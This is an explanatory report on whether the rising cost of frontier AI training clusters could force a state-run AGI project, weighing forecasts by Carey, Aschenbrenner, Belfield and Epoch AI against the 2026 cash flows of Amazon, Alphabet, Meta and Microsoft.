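# Will the Cost of Training AI Force a Government AGI Project?

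## The argument, step by step, and who has made it

Developers train a modern AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good. This computation is called a training run, and researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The chips are part of a training cluster, which also includes the buildings, networks and power supply they need, and which remains in use after a run ends. The largest runs have grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, so the cost of staying at the front of the field has risen steeply.

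Since 2024, some writers have argued that if the best AI systems come to cost more than any company can raise, governments will have to pay for them and will end up running the work. The goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes as technology that can do and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Other authors set the bar higher or lower. A government AGI project is an effort to build such a system that a state both funds and directs, whether it owns the companies or works through contracts. Nationalization is narrower, because it requires a state to take ownership or control of a company. A subsidy, a contract or a minority stake does not count.

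The "cost of a model" can mean the cost of renting the chips to train it or the cost of the whole cluster. People often say that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, cost $100 million, roughly the price of renting the chips for three months. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his manuscript *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner calls this a mistake. He argues that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and that a developer also needs the machines for trial experiments, failed runs and other models. He therefore counts the whole cluster, which he estimates cost about $500 million. It held the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which come to $250 million at $25,000 each, and chips make up only about half of a cluster's cost.

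Amortising the cluster, which means charging a run only for the share of the cluster's working life it uses, gives roughly the smaller number. But someone has to pay the full purchase price first. Company accounts list spending on assets that last for years as capital expenditure, or capex, and this is the sum that matters for who can pay. The most likely private payers are the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet.

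### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that cost will force a government AGI project goes like this:

1. The cost of the largest training run, and of the cluster behind it, keeps rising.
2. That cost passes what private funders can pay, or what they are willing to pay.
3. Nothing else closes the gap, such as cheaper methods, a slower pace, companies pooling their money or investors from abroad.
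4. A state can pay, and chooses to.
5. The state that pays takes charge of the work.

The strong claim that cost will force a government AGI project depends on all five premises being true. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones above it were true, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The claim that only government money can close the funding gap is easy to overlook. When something gets too expensive, people usually don't buy it. A training run that nobody can afford may not happen, or may happen some years later on cheaper chips. Foreign money could also close the gap. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Middle Eastern autocracies were already offering AI developers power and giant clusters. He wants American companies to refuse on security grounds, but such an offer would cover the shortfall without Washington spending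 anything.

A company's ability to pay is also different from its willingness. It may have the cash but doubt the return, or expect a good return but find no lender. In the second case, a government promise to cover the lender's losses might be enough to secure the loan, and can leave the company in charge.

A state might also step in for reasons unrelated to money, even if the firms have plenty of it. It may fear theft or sabotage, or dislike a private firm holding something like a weapon. So a government AGI project would not confirm the cost argument. To confirm it, one would want to see developers try and fail to raise the money before the state came in as funder.

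### Forecasts that the money would run out

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for that growth. Computation was growing tenfold about every year, while chips were getting cheaper by a factor of ten only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment to date, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. He set the limit for private spending at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. At that rate, the cost would reach $20 billion, a 2,000-fold increase, in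 about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion in 5 to 6 years.

A government's larger budget would extend the trend surprisingly little. A budget ten times as large pays for one more tenfold increase, which takes a little over a year on this trend. Carey offered his figures as upper bounds and inferred from them that the trend would have to end. He included the government as the richest buyer he could think of, and he does not predict that it will buy.

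In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices. They put the cost of a petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, at about $450. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took some 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million on deliberately low assumptions. On the trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would take just over a million, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, a year's spending on the Apollo programme in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

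Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, because nobody would spend a country's GDP on one model. They suspected the slowdown had already begun, and GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computation the trend line predicted for its release date. They advised policymakers to invest in researchers and algorithms rather than count on outspending rivals on computing power. Their conclusion does not mention a state takeover.

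Growth seems to have been slower than the 2018 estimate. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning*, which cites both forecasts and agrees that spending cannot grow faster than the economy for many years, puts the doubling time since the start of the deep-learning era at six months. At that rate, Carey's calculation has costs rising tenfold every 1.9 to 2.8 years. Spending would then reach his private-sector ceiling between late 2024 and late 2027, rather than in 2022 or early 2023, and his government ceiling between late 2026 and late 2030. The ceilings themselves also moved. By 2024 Aschenbrenner expected Microsoft and Google each to spend $50 billion or more on capex that year, over twice what Carey had allowed for the private sector's largest experiment. Two ordinary changes in the inputs make a large difference to the forecast, which is a good reason to distrust any single date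 for when the money runs out.

### Aschenbrenner: control first, money second

*Situational Awareness*, which Kannegieter dates to June 4, 2024, describes both a trillion-dollar cluster, tentatively dated to about 2030, and a government project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's own reasoning connects the two less closely than Axios (2024) does, though it is easy to take the cluster for the cause of the project. The Axios article, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, puts a record corporate bond sale and a national defence project two items apart in a single numbered list.

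In the chapter on clusters, he expects companies to pay for them. He predicts that a big technology company will reach AI revenue of $100 billion a year by about 2026. At that point, he thinks, each of the big technology companies would put many hundreds of billions of dollars into the next round, and one of them would probably hold the first corporate bond sale of several hundred billion dollars. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks an AI that automated even a fraction of their work would later pay for the trillion-dollar cluster.

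He also denies that money is holding the builders back. Willingness to spend, he writes, "doesn't even seem to be the binding constraint at the moment"; people in San Francisco were asking where to find 10 gigawatts of power. The trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thinks about $100 billion of new natural gas plants could supply it, and he blames climate commitments, permitting and utility regulation for obstructing them. At this stage he mostly wants the government to remove rules, which costs the Treasury very little. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts that extends into May 2026, finds that his emphasis on power over chips later became the industry's consensus, and reports that lead times for large gas turbines reached six years. A bigger budget, public or private, doesn't by itself shorten that wait.

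Aschenbrenner mentions the state as a possible funder only in passing in this chapter. He says the largest cluster would need hundreds of power plants, then adds, "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." His concern there is physical scale. After the argument about wages, he writes that "if nothing else" the national security stakes could well motivate a government project that bundles the nation's resources. This is the closest he comes to the cost argument, but even here the state is a fallback behind AI revenue, and its motive is security.

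One more remark, which he puts in brackets, matters a good deal. He thinks it pretty likely that AGI will need a cluster of only about $100 billion, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster is for superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than people, or for AGI in case it turns out harder than he expects. On his numbers, then, companies could probably build AGI with no public money at all. (The chapter ends with a broad hint that the shares of Nvidia and its chipmaker TSMC were still too cheap, which is worth remembering when weighing its investment figures.)

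In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will be running "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His main reason is espionage. He doubts that any private company could keep its models from Chinese intelligence, because that would take intrusive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, much of which only a state can provide. He also objects to leaving a chief executive in sole command of something he compares to a nuclear arsenal. He fears that commercial rivals would race through the most dangerous period, when AI systems are improving AI systems, without slowing down to solve safety problems. And he wants a state to lead a coalition of democracies and enforce limits on everyone else. He says security alone is "in some sense" sufficient to make the project necessary, but he doesn't say the same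 of cost.

The triggers he imagines fit this. Scientists and officials might come to agree that AGI is close, an AI system might help a novice towards a biological weapon or hack a critical system by itself, or somebody might discover Chinese agents inside the leading laboratories. He does not list a failed fundraising as a trigger.

Public money comes afterwards, when Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved because the sums are so large and because someone should check the executive. But companies pay for the same trillion-dollar cluster in the other chapter, and he doesn't explain the change. How the details shake out, he writes, "is a story for another day." The most natural reading is that Washington first decides it must be in charge, then pays in order to build faster and bigger. In the cost argument, the need for public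 money comes first and government control follows. Aschenbrenner's forecast doesn't start from that need, so good news about technology companies' finances does little to weaken it.

Aschenbrenner guesses that the project will be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, with a relationship like the one the Department of Defense has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would agree to merge more or less voluntarily. He doesn't expect a takeover like that of the coal industry in the 1940s, though he allows that researchers might end up on the military's payroll. He notes that a joint venture would be an unprecedentedly private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction. He presents all this as a prediction rather than a wish. Kannegieter objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumptions behind the claim that AGI is imminent. If AGI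 is further off than Aschenbrenner thinks, so is the alarm that is supposed to start the project.

### Belfield: a cluster beyond the reach of companies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the trillion-dollar cluster described in *Situational Awareness* "would likely be out of the reach of companies and require a state effort." Aschenbrenner stops short of that claim. Belfield thinks the biggest companies in the world might still manage a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, although they would be "betting the company".

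His estimates cover seven generations of models and are in 2023 dollars. From GPT-5 onwards, the names refer to system sizes, so a product later sold under one of those names may not match its row.

| Generation | Date of run | Training run | Cluster | Cluster size (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million | hundreds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million | 1,000 |
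| GPT-4 | 2022 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 |
| GPT-5 | 2025? | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 | 2028? | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million |
| GPT-7 | 2030? | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million |
| GPT-8 | 2030 or later | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion | 100 million |

The cluster costs about ten times as much as the run in every row, and from GPT-3 on each generation costs about ten times as much as the last. Belfield notes that this agrees with a 2024 press interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that year's frontier models cost around $1 billion to train and that the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. Amodei's figures cover only the price, not who pays it. Belfield also says that his proposals assume more computation will keep producing better models.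 If that stopped, or if better algorithms made large runs unnecessary, the proposals would lose much of their point.

He thinks companies could afford every row except the last, but he gives little evidence for that limit. He mentions that TSMC and Exxon have capex of $20 to $30 billion a year and that large corporate megaprojects, such as oil fields and gas terminals, have cost $20 to $50 billion. These figures show that spending a trillion dollars would be unprecedented, but not how much Microsoft or Alphabet, the companies that would be asked for the money, could raise if they believed the investment would pay off.

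For the way rising costs turn into public funding, Belfield looks to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Accelerators outgrew the budgets of single research groups, then of universities, then of small countries, until governments pooled their money. The comparison limps in one respect that bears directly on cost. Investors were not queuing up to build particle colliders for profit, whereas Belfield himself says that companies see a clear financial return in frontier AI and already stand ready to invest tens of billions. The difference that bothers him more is military use, and for this reason he prefers the F-35 fighter as a model: an American-led programme in which allies share the costs and get access in tiers, with Lockheed Martin as lead contractor. (He concedes that it is notorious for overruns.)

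Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The governments would agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips. The pilot would train one frontier model, and if it succeeded, each new cluster would be larger. Chipmakers would then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, to give the remaining private and national projects a reason to join. In the last phase, the partnership would become a forum for arms-control agreements with adversaries. Belfield ranks this plan above a private or a purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it last on feasibility, with private projects first.

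Belfield also doubts that a state would pay the whole cost. Governments borrowed enormous sums for the world wars, but successive US administrations have said they will not borrow trillions for clean energy, and he thinks politicians will see advanced AI more as a long-term challenge, like climate change, than as an emergency. He expects the US government to use limited public funds to attract larger private investment. Sharing the cost is the first advantage he lists for letting companies and allies into an American project.

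Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions, expropriating them would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and the US government has hardly any recent experience running nationalized companies. Its main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, works mainly by making companies fill government orders first. He expects the companies to take part willingly and profit from the result, with the US government as the primary decision-maker. The government would then have the final say over clusters for which private investors had paid a large part of the cost, so even in Belfield's version, control doesn't simply go to whoever provides the money.

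## What the largest training run costs

Belfield's table lists two prices for each generation of model, one for the training run and one for the cluster. Two other sums appear in the same debate, and writers often switch from one figure to another without saying so.

The smallest of them is the amortised cost of the final run, the one that produces the finished model. For GPT-4, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put it at $40 million, including electricity. The hardware for that run cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times as much. (Aschenbrenner's $500 million for the same cluster shows how rough these estimates are.)

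A developer's yearly spending on research computing covers trial runs, failed runs and fine-tuning as well as the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. For GPT-4 that would mean roughly $50 million to $160 million, and a developer usually works on more than one model at a time.

The industry's total capital expenditure is far larger than the cost of its largest training cluster, because it pays for many clusters and for chips that serve customers rather than train models. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, while the largest training cluster of that year would cost tens of billions. He noted that only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100 chips were in its largest training clusters. Total AI spending therefore doesn't show what a single training run costs,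 and a run can cost little even if the cluster it uses is expensive.

### Pricing a single run

Cottier and colleagues start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. The hardware outlives the run, but it loses value as newer chips do more per dollar. They set this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after one year (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72). They then charge the run for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

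amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Suppose a chip sells for $25,000 and goes into a run a year after it came on the market. It starts the run worth about $18,000, and 90 days of work cost about $1,430, a little under 6% of the purchase price, which is why a run costs so much less than the cluster it uses.

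The researchers estimated the trend from 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. The amortised cost of training them, including electricity, grew 2.4 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months. The trend line accounts for only 58% of the variation in cost. Using cloud rental prices instead gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, though the individual costs were about twice as high. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google doesn't sell them, raised the growth rate to about 3 times a year.

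If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest run will cost a little over $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues conclude that only the best-funded organisations will then be able to pay for frontier models, which is a much weaker claim than that no company will be able to.

Besides hardware and electricity, developing a model requires experiments and staff. The study counted all of these costs for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Salaries and company shares for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity only 2% to 6%.

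### A trillion-dollar cluster, used for 100 days

The gap between the cost of a run and the cost of its cluster matters most at the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind. If a company builds a cluster for $1 trillion and writes it off evenly over five years, the cluster costs $200 billion a year, or about $548 million a day. A run that uses the whole cluster for 100 days therefore costs about $55 billion in hardware. If the cluster draws 100 gigawatts (GW), the run consumes 240 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $14 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour.

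The run therefore costs about $69 billion, or 7% of the cluster's price. With the steeper depreciation that Cottier and colleagues use, the hardware charge would be closer to $88 billion, so the choice of accounting method changes the estimate by more than the total cost of electricity.

But the buyer has to pay full price for the chips, even though the training run uses them for only 100 days. Investors have to put up the trillion before training starts, and they get it back only if the cluster also makes money on the other 1,700 or so days.

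When an AI developer rents chips, another company still has to buy them. OpenAI, for example, uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, that belongs to the software company Oracle, which has to buy the chips.

### Runs since GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues' data end in 2023, and developers publish little about what they spend. Amodei said that a single run in 2024 would cost close to $1 billion, which is at least five times what the trend implies for that year. Cottier and colleagues interpret his figure as the amortised cost, but he may have included costs that they leave out.

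A rough estimate is possible for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, considers a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, which was then the largest to date. Grok 4 therefore took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware, 300 megawatts (MW) of power and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If xAI trained Grok 4 there at 30% of peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for its larger run, the training took about 96 days.

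Grok 4's training run used roughly $370 million of hardware, written off over five years, and $40 million of electricity. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation assumptions, the total is closer to $640 million. Their trend line gives about $300 million for mid-2025, so Grok 4 probably cost more than the trend suggests, though not vastly more. A lower training speed would raise the estimate.

The largest cluster sets a ceiling on what a training run can cost in 2026. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, and the largest it knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The computing hardware there can draw 1,246 MW. In August 2026, when the site had 946 MW, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capital cost at $35.8 billion. If capital cost rises in proportion to power, the site's is now about $47 billion. A run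 that used the whole site for 100 days would cost about $2.8 billion, including electricity. A real run there very likely costs less, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site.

The table projects these starting points to 2030 at two growth rates. The first, 2.4 times a year, comes from Cottier and colleagues. The second, 3.5 times a year, is within the range they found when they excluded models trained on Google's chips.

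| Starting point | Run cost at start | 2030 at 2.4 times a year | 2030 at 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | $18 billion | $257 billion |
| Amodei's claim for 2024 | $1 billion | $191 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Grok 4, 2025 (worked out above) | $410 million | $33 billion | $215 billion |
| All of Colossus 2 for 100 days, 2026 (ceiling) | $2.8 billion | $93 billion | $420 billion |

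The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. In the Grok 4 row, the growth rate alone makes a sixfold difference. Starting from the $7 billion of hardware behind that run, the cluster would cost about $560 billion in 2030 at the slower rate and $3.7 trillion at the faster one. The existing data can't rule out either rate, so the cluster could still cost well under $1 trillion in 2030 or could pass that mark about a year earlier. The $1.8 trillion figure for a run is hard to believe. The cluster costs some twenty times as much as the run, so it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Either Amodei counted more than the amortised cost, or growth that fast can't last until 2030.

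### Aschenbrenner's table against what companies have built

Aschenbrenner projected the training cluster by extending the growth in training computation, roughly threefold a year, to the end of the decade. He describes the projections as rough, back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Year | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
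| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

His 2026 row has held up very well. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, draws a little over 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. Other sites are similar in scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW and $39.3 billion in October 2026, and Abilene at 824 MW and $31.2 billion in November.

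There are reasons to be cautious about this match. All of these numbers are estimates, and Epoch expects about one in five of its power figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch also warns that a data centre may run many jobs at once for several users, whereas Aschenbrenner's table covers training clusters. The match does show that private companies have paid for sites of the size and price he expected for 2026.

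Aschenbrenner's 2028 projection, of 10 GW and the equivalent of 10 million H100s, looks much less likely. The largest site by power on Epoch AI's list of projects under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, less than a quarter of his figure. The largest by computing power in Epoch's June 2026 projections is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. A bigger site could still appear before the end of that year, because Epoch counts a project only once construction has started, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

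The price in the 2030 row also needs correcting. Aschenbrenner puts the cost of a 100 GW cluster at somewhat over $1 trillion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's estimates put New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 at about $38 billion per gigawatt each. At that price, a 100 GW cluster would cost $3.8 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 26 GW. The gap is similar per unit of computing power. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each H100-equivalent, while the 2030 row implies $10,000. The price may well fall, but it would have to fall by two thirds in about four years to match the 2030 row.

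The trillion-dollar cluster could arrive when Aschenbrenner expected but be much smaller. By Epoch's count, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from Colossus 2 at today's price per gigawatt, a site would reach 26 GW and cost $1 trillion around mid-2030. But construction is already behind that pace, since the trend implies more than 4 GW by the time Fairwater reaches 2.3 GW. If the ten-month doubling started from Fairwater instead, at a cost of roughly $86 billion, a site would reach $1 trillion around mid-2031.

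Pilz and colleagues estimate a much lower cost. They fitted trends to the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by a factor of 2.0. If those trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. Their estimate counts only hardware, which explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from the slower growth rate.

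The largest cluster has recently grown faster than the trend. Epoch AI reports that the most expensive cluster cost $200 million in June 2022 and over $7 billion three years later, a rise of about 3.3 times a year. The low starting figure makes growth look faster, since Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4's hardware, also from 2022, is four times as high. The evidence on power is clearer. Doubling every year from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 950 MW by November 2026, and Colossus 2 has roughly a third more. The most defensible forecast seems to be that the largest cluster in 2030 will cost between $200 billion and $1 trillion, though the top of that range would require sites much larger than any now under construction.

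### What could slow the bill

The growth rates above already account for the falling price of computation. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the speed of leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, so a unit of computing capacity became about a quarter cheaper each year. Developers spent the savings, and a lot of new money, on bigger clusters. Cheaper computation will slow the growth in training costs only if its price falls faster than before, or if developers' demand for it grows more slowly.

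A developer can also train for longer. Running a cluster for 200 days instead of 100 doubles both the computation and the amortised cost, but the developer doesn't have to raise more money for chips. Training times have been growing by a factor of about 1.2 a year, according to the figures Cottier and colleagues use. Longer training delays the finished model, which a company in a close race may not accept.

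Better algorithms help developers who wait more than those at the frontier. Aschenbrenner estimates that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues, in calculating depreciation, use a rate at which chips' computation per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year. Together, these rates cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 4.4 each year. After two years, a model that would have needed a $1 trillion cluster would need one costing about $50 billion.

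The algorithmic part of this estimate is rough, and past gains may not carry over to abilities no model has yet. But if AGI takes a fixed level of performance, a company that can't afford it now may only have to wait for the cost to fall. Falling costs don't help a developer stay ahead of its rivals, because the rivals have the better algorithms too, and the largest cluster still gives an advantage.

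Spreading a run over several sites helps with power more than with cost. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites then exchange their adjustments to keep the copies the same. The links between sites have to be fast enough that the chips don't sit idle. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would spread 10 GW over several sites and use about 3.7 million chips for roughly 100 days. At the current $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would still cost about $380 billion. But several owners could share that cost, each borrowing against its own site, so no single company would have to raise the whole sum.

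If money doesn't stop the growth, power probably will. Pilz and colleagues think chip production and investment can probably keep up with their trend to 2030, but the trend would require 9 GW at one site, more than any existing industrial facility uses. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas to generate the power would be easy to find. He calculated that 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. Turbines and generators would be harder to obtain.

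A power plant costs far less than the data centre it supplies. On Aschenbrenner's numbers, a gigawatt of gas plant costs about $1 billion and the data centre $38 billion, so a developer could pay three times the going rate for the plant and add only about 5% to its total bill. Developers struggle to get power early, so companies look for ways around the grid. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported in 2025 that xAI was renting gas turbines from Solaris and accounted for 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book. xAI put turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

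Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses, of several gigawatts each, also plan to build and run their own power supply off the grid. Many of these campuses may never get built. But xAI needed two thirds of one supplier's orders for little more than a gigawatt, and the cluster in Aschenbrenner's 2030 row would need nearly ninety times as much power.

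Chip supply also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The 2030 cluster alone would hold almost seven times that number. Aschenbrenner calculated that a full year of TSMC's most advanced production could supply it if every chip went to that one site. He expected tighter shortages in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, because those industries had less capacity to divert from other products.

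Supplying the whole AI industry on Aschenbrenner's trend would take dozens of new chip factories at about $20 billion each. With memory, packaging and networking plants, the investment could exceed $1 trillion. Chipmakers would have to raise that money themselves, years before the cluster opens, based on a guess about how many chips AI developers will want. Aschenbrenner worried that TSMC wasn't trying to expand fast enough, since it expected its AI business to grow by only 50% a year. If chipmakers stay that cautious, developers will run short of chips while they still have money to spend.

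## What companies can pay from profits, borrowing and new shares

Whether developers run out of chips or money first depends on how much they can raise, and reported profit is a poor guide to that. Alphabet (2026) reported net income of $174.8 billion for the first half of the year, but this reflects $135.8 billion of pre-tax gains on shares and bonds it owned, which don't count as cash from its business. Its operating cash flow, the cash its operations produced before it bought any long-lived assets, was $84.9 billion.

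The most a company can put into capital expenditure in a year, its private ceiling, is then:

private ceiling = operating cash flow − dividends − buybacks − other investment + net new debt + new shares + partners' money

Buybacks return cash to shareholders by purchasing the company's own shares. Other investment covers acquisitions and stakes in other firms. Net new debt is borrowing minus repayments, and partners' money is what outsiders put into projects that the company doesn't wholly own. A company can spend above the ceiling for a while by drawing down its savings.

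Management decides most of what it subtracts from operating cash flow, but the last three terms depend on lenders, share buyers and partners, who can all refuse. The ceiling therefore depends on their opinion of AI, and it can fall even in a year when the company's own business is doing well.

### Cash and spending at the four largest payers

Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, shows how far a company can pay for its building programme from its own operations. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Alphabet and Meta (2026). It was also negative at Amazon (2026) over the twelve months to September. Of the four companies, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

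| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
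| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | at most about $64 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Amazon's capex in the table is the difference between its two cash-flow figures. Microsoft's operating cash flow is an upper limit, because its capex figure includes leased equipment that it pays for over several years.

The four plans total about $730 billion, compared with the $450 billion that Semafor's *Berkshire to invest $10 billion in Alphabet in major AI bet* gives for 2025. At the rates in the table, the four companies' combined operating cash flow is at most $725 billion a year, so together they are spending roughly all of it before paying any dividends.

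Capex has also been growing faster than the operating cash flow that pays for it. Capex is rising by about 62% this year, while operating cash flow rose 29% at Amazon over the year to September and 33% at Alphabet in the first half. If capex grew 62% again in 2027 and operating cash flow grew 30%, the four companies would be about $240 billion short.

None of these companies has given a figure for 2027, but all have hinted at higher spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more", according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase. Meta hasn't finished its budget but intends to keep investing aggressively, and it must also pay up to $18.6 billion to settle litigation over teenagers' mental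 health.

Microsoft's position is more comfortable, partly because it spent almost $5 billion less than it had forecast for the quarter. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that the company blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late. Microsoft also repaid $4.85 billion of debt in the quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. It expects capex of $50 billion in the following quarter and positive free cash flow for the year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

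### Alphabet's sum in full

Alphabet's cash-flow statement for January to June 2026 has an entry for every term in the formula. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Term | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 |
| Dividends | −5.2 |
| Buybacks | 0 |
| Payments linked to employees' share awards | −12.1 |
| Acquisitions, stakes in other companies and other investment | −55.4 |
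| **Own cash left for capex** | **12.1** |
| New debt, minus repayments | +51.0 |
| New shares | +49.6 |
| Outside money for subsidiaries, minus other financing costs | +3.1 |
| **Private ceiling** | **115.7** |
| Capex | −80.6 |
| Added to cash and securities | 35.1 |

Alphabet spent most of its operating cash on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Without those purchases, it would still have had only $67.6 billion of its own cash for $80.6 billion of capex. It raised far more from outside than it needed for its spending, and put $35 billion aside.

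Alphabet has already made the easiest saving by stopping share buybacks, on which it spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. It has no buybacks left to cut, and its dividend is too small for a cut to free much money.

The cash figure also lags behind the building work. At the end of June, Alphabet owed suppliers $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

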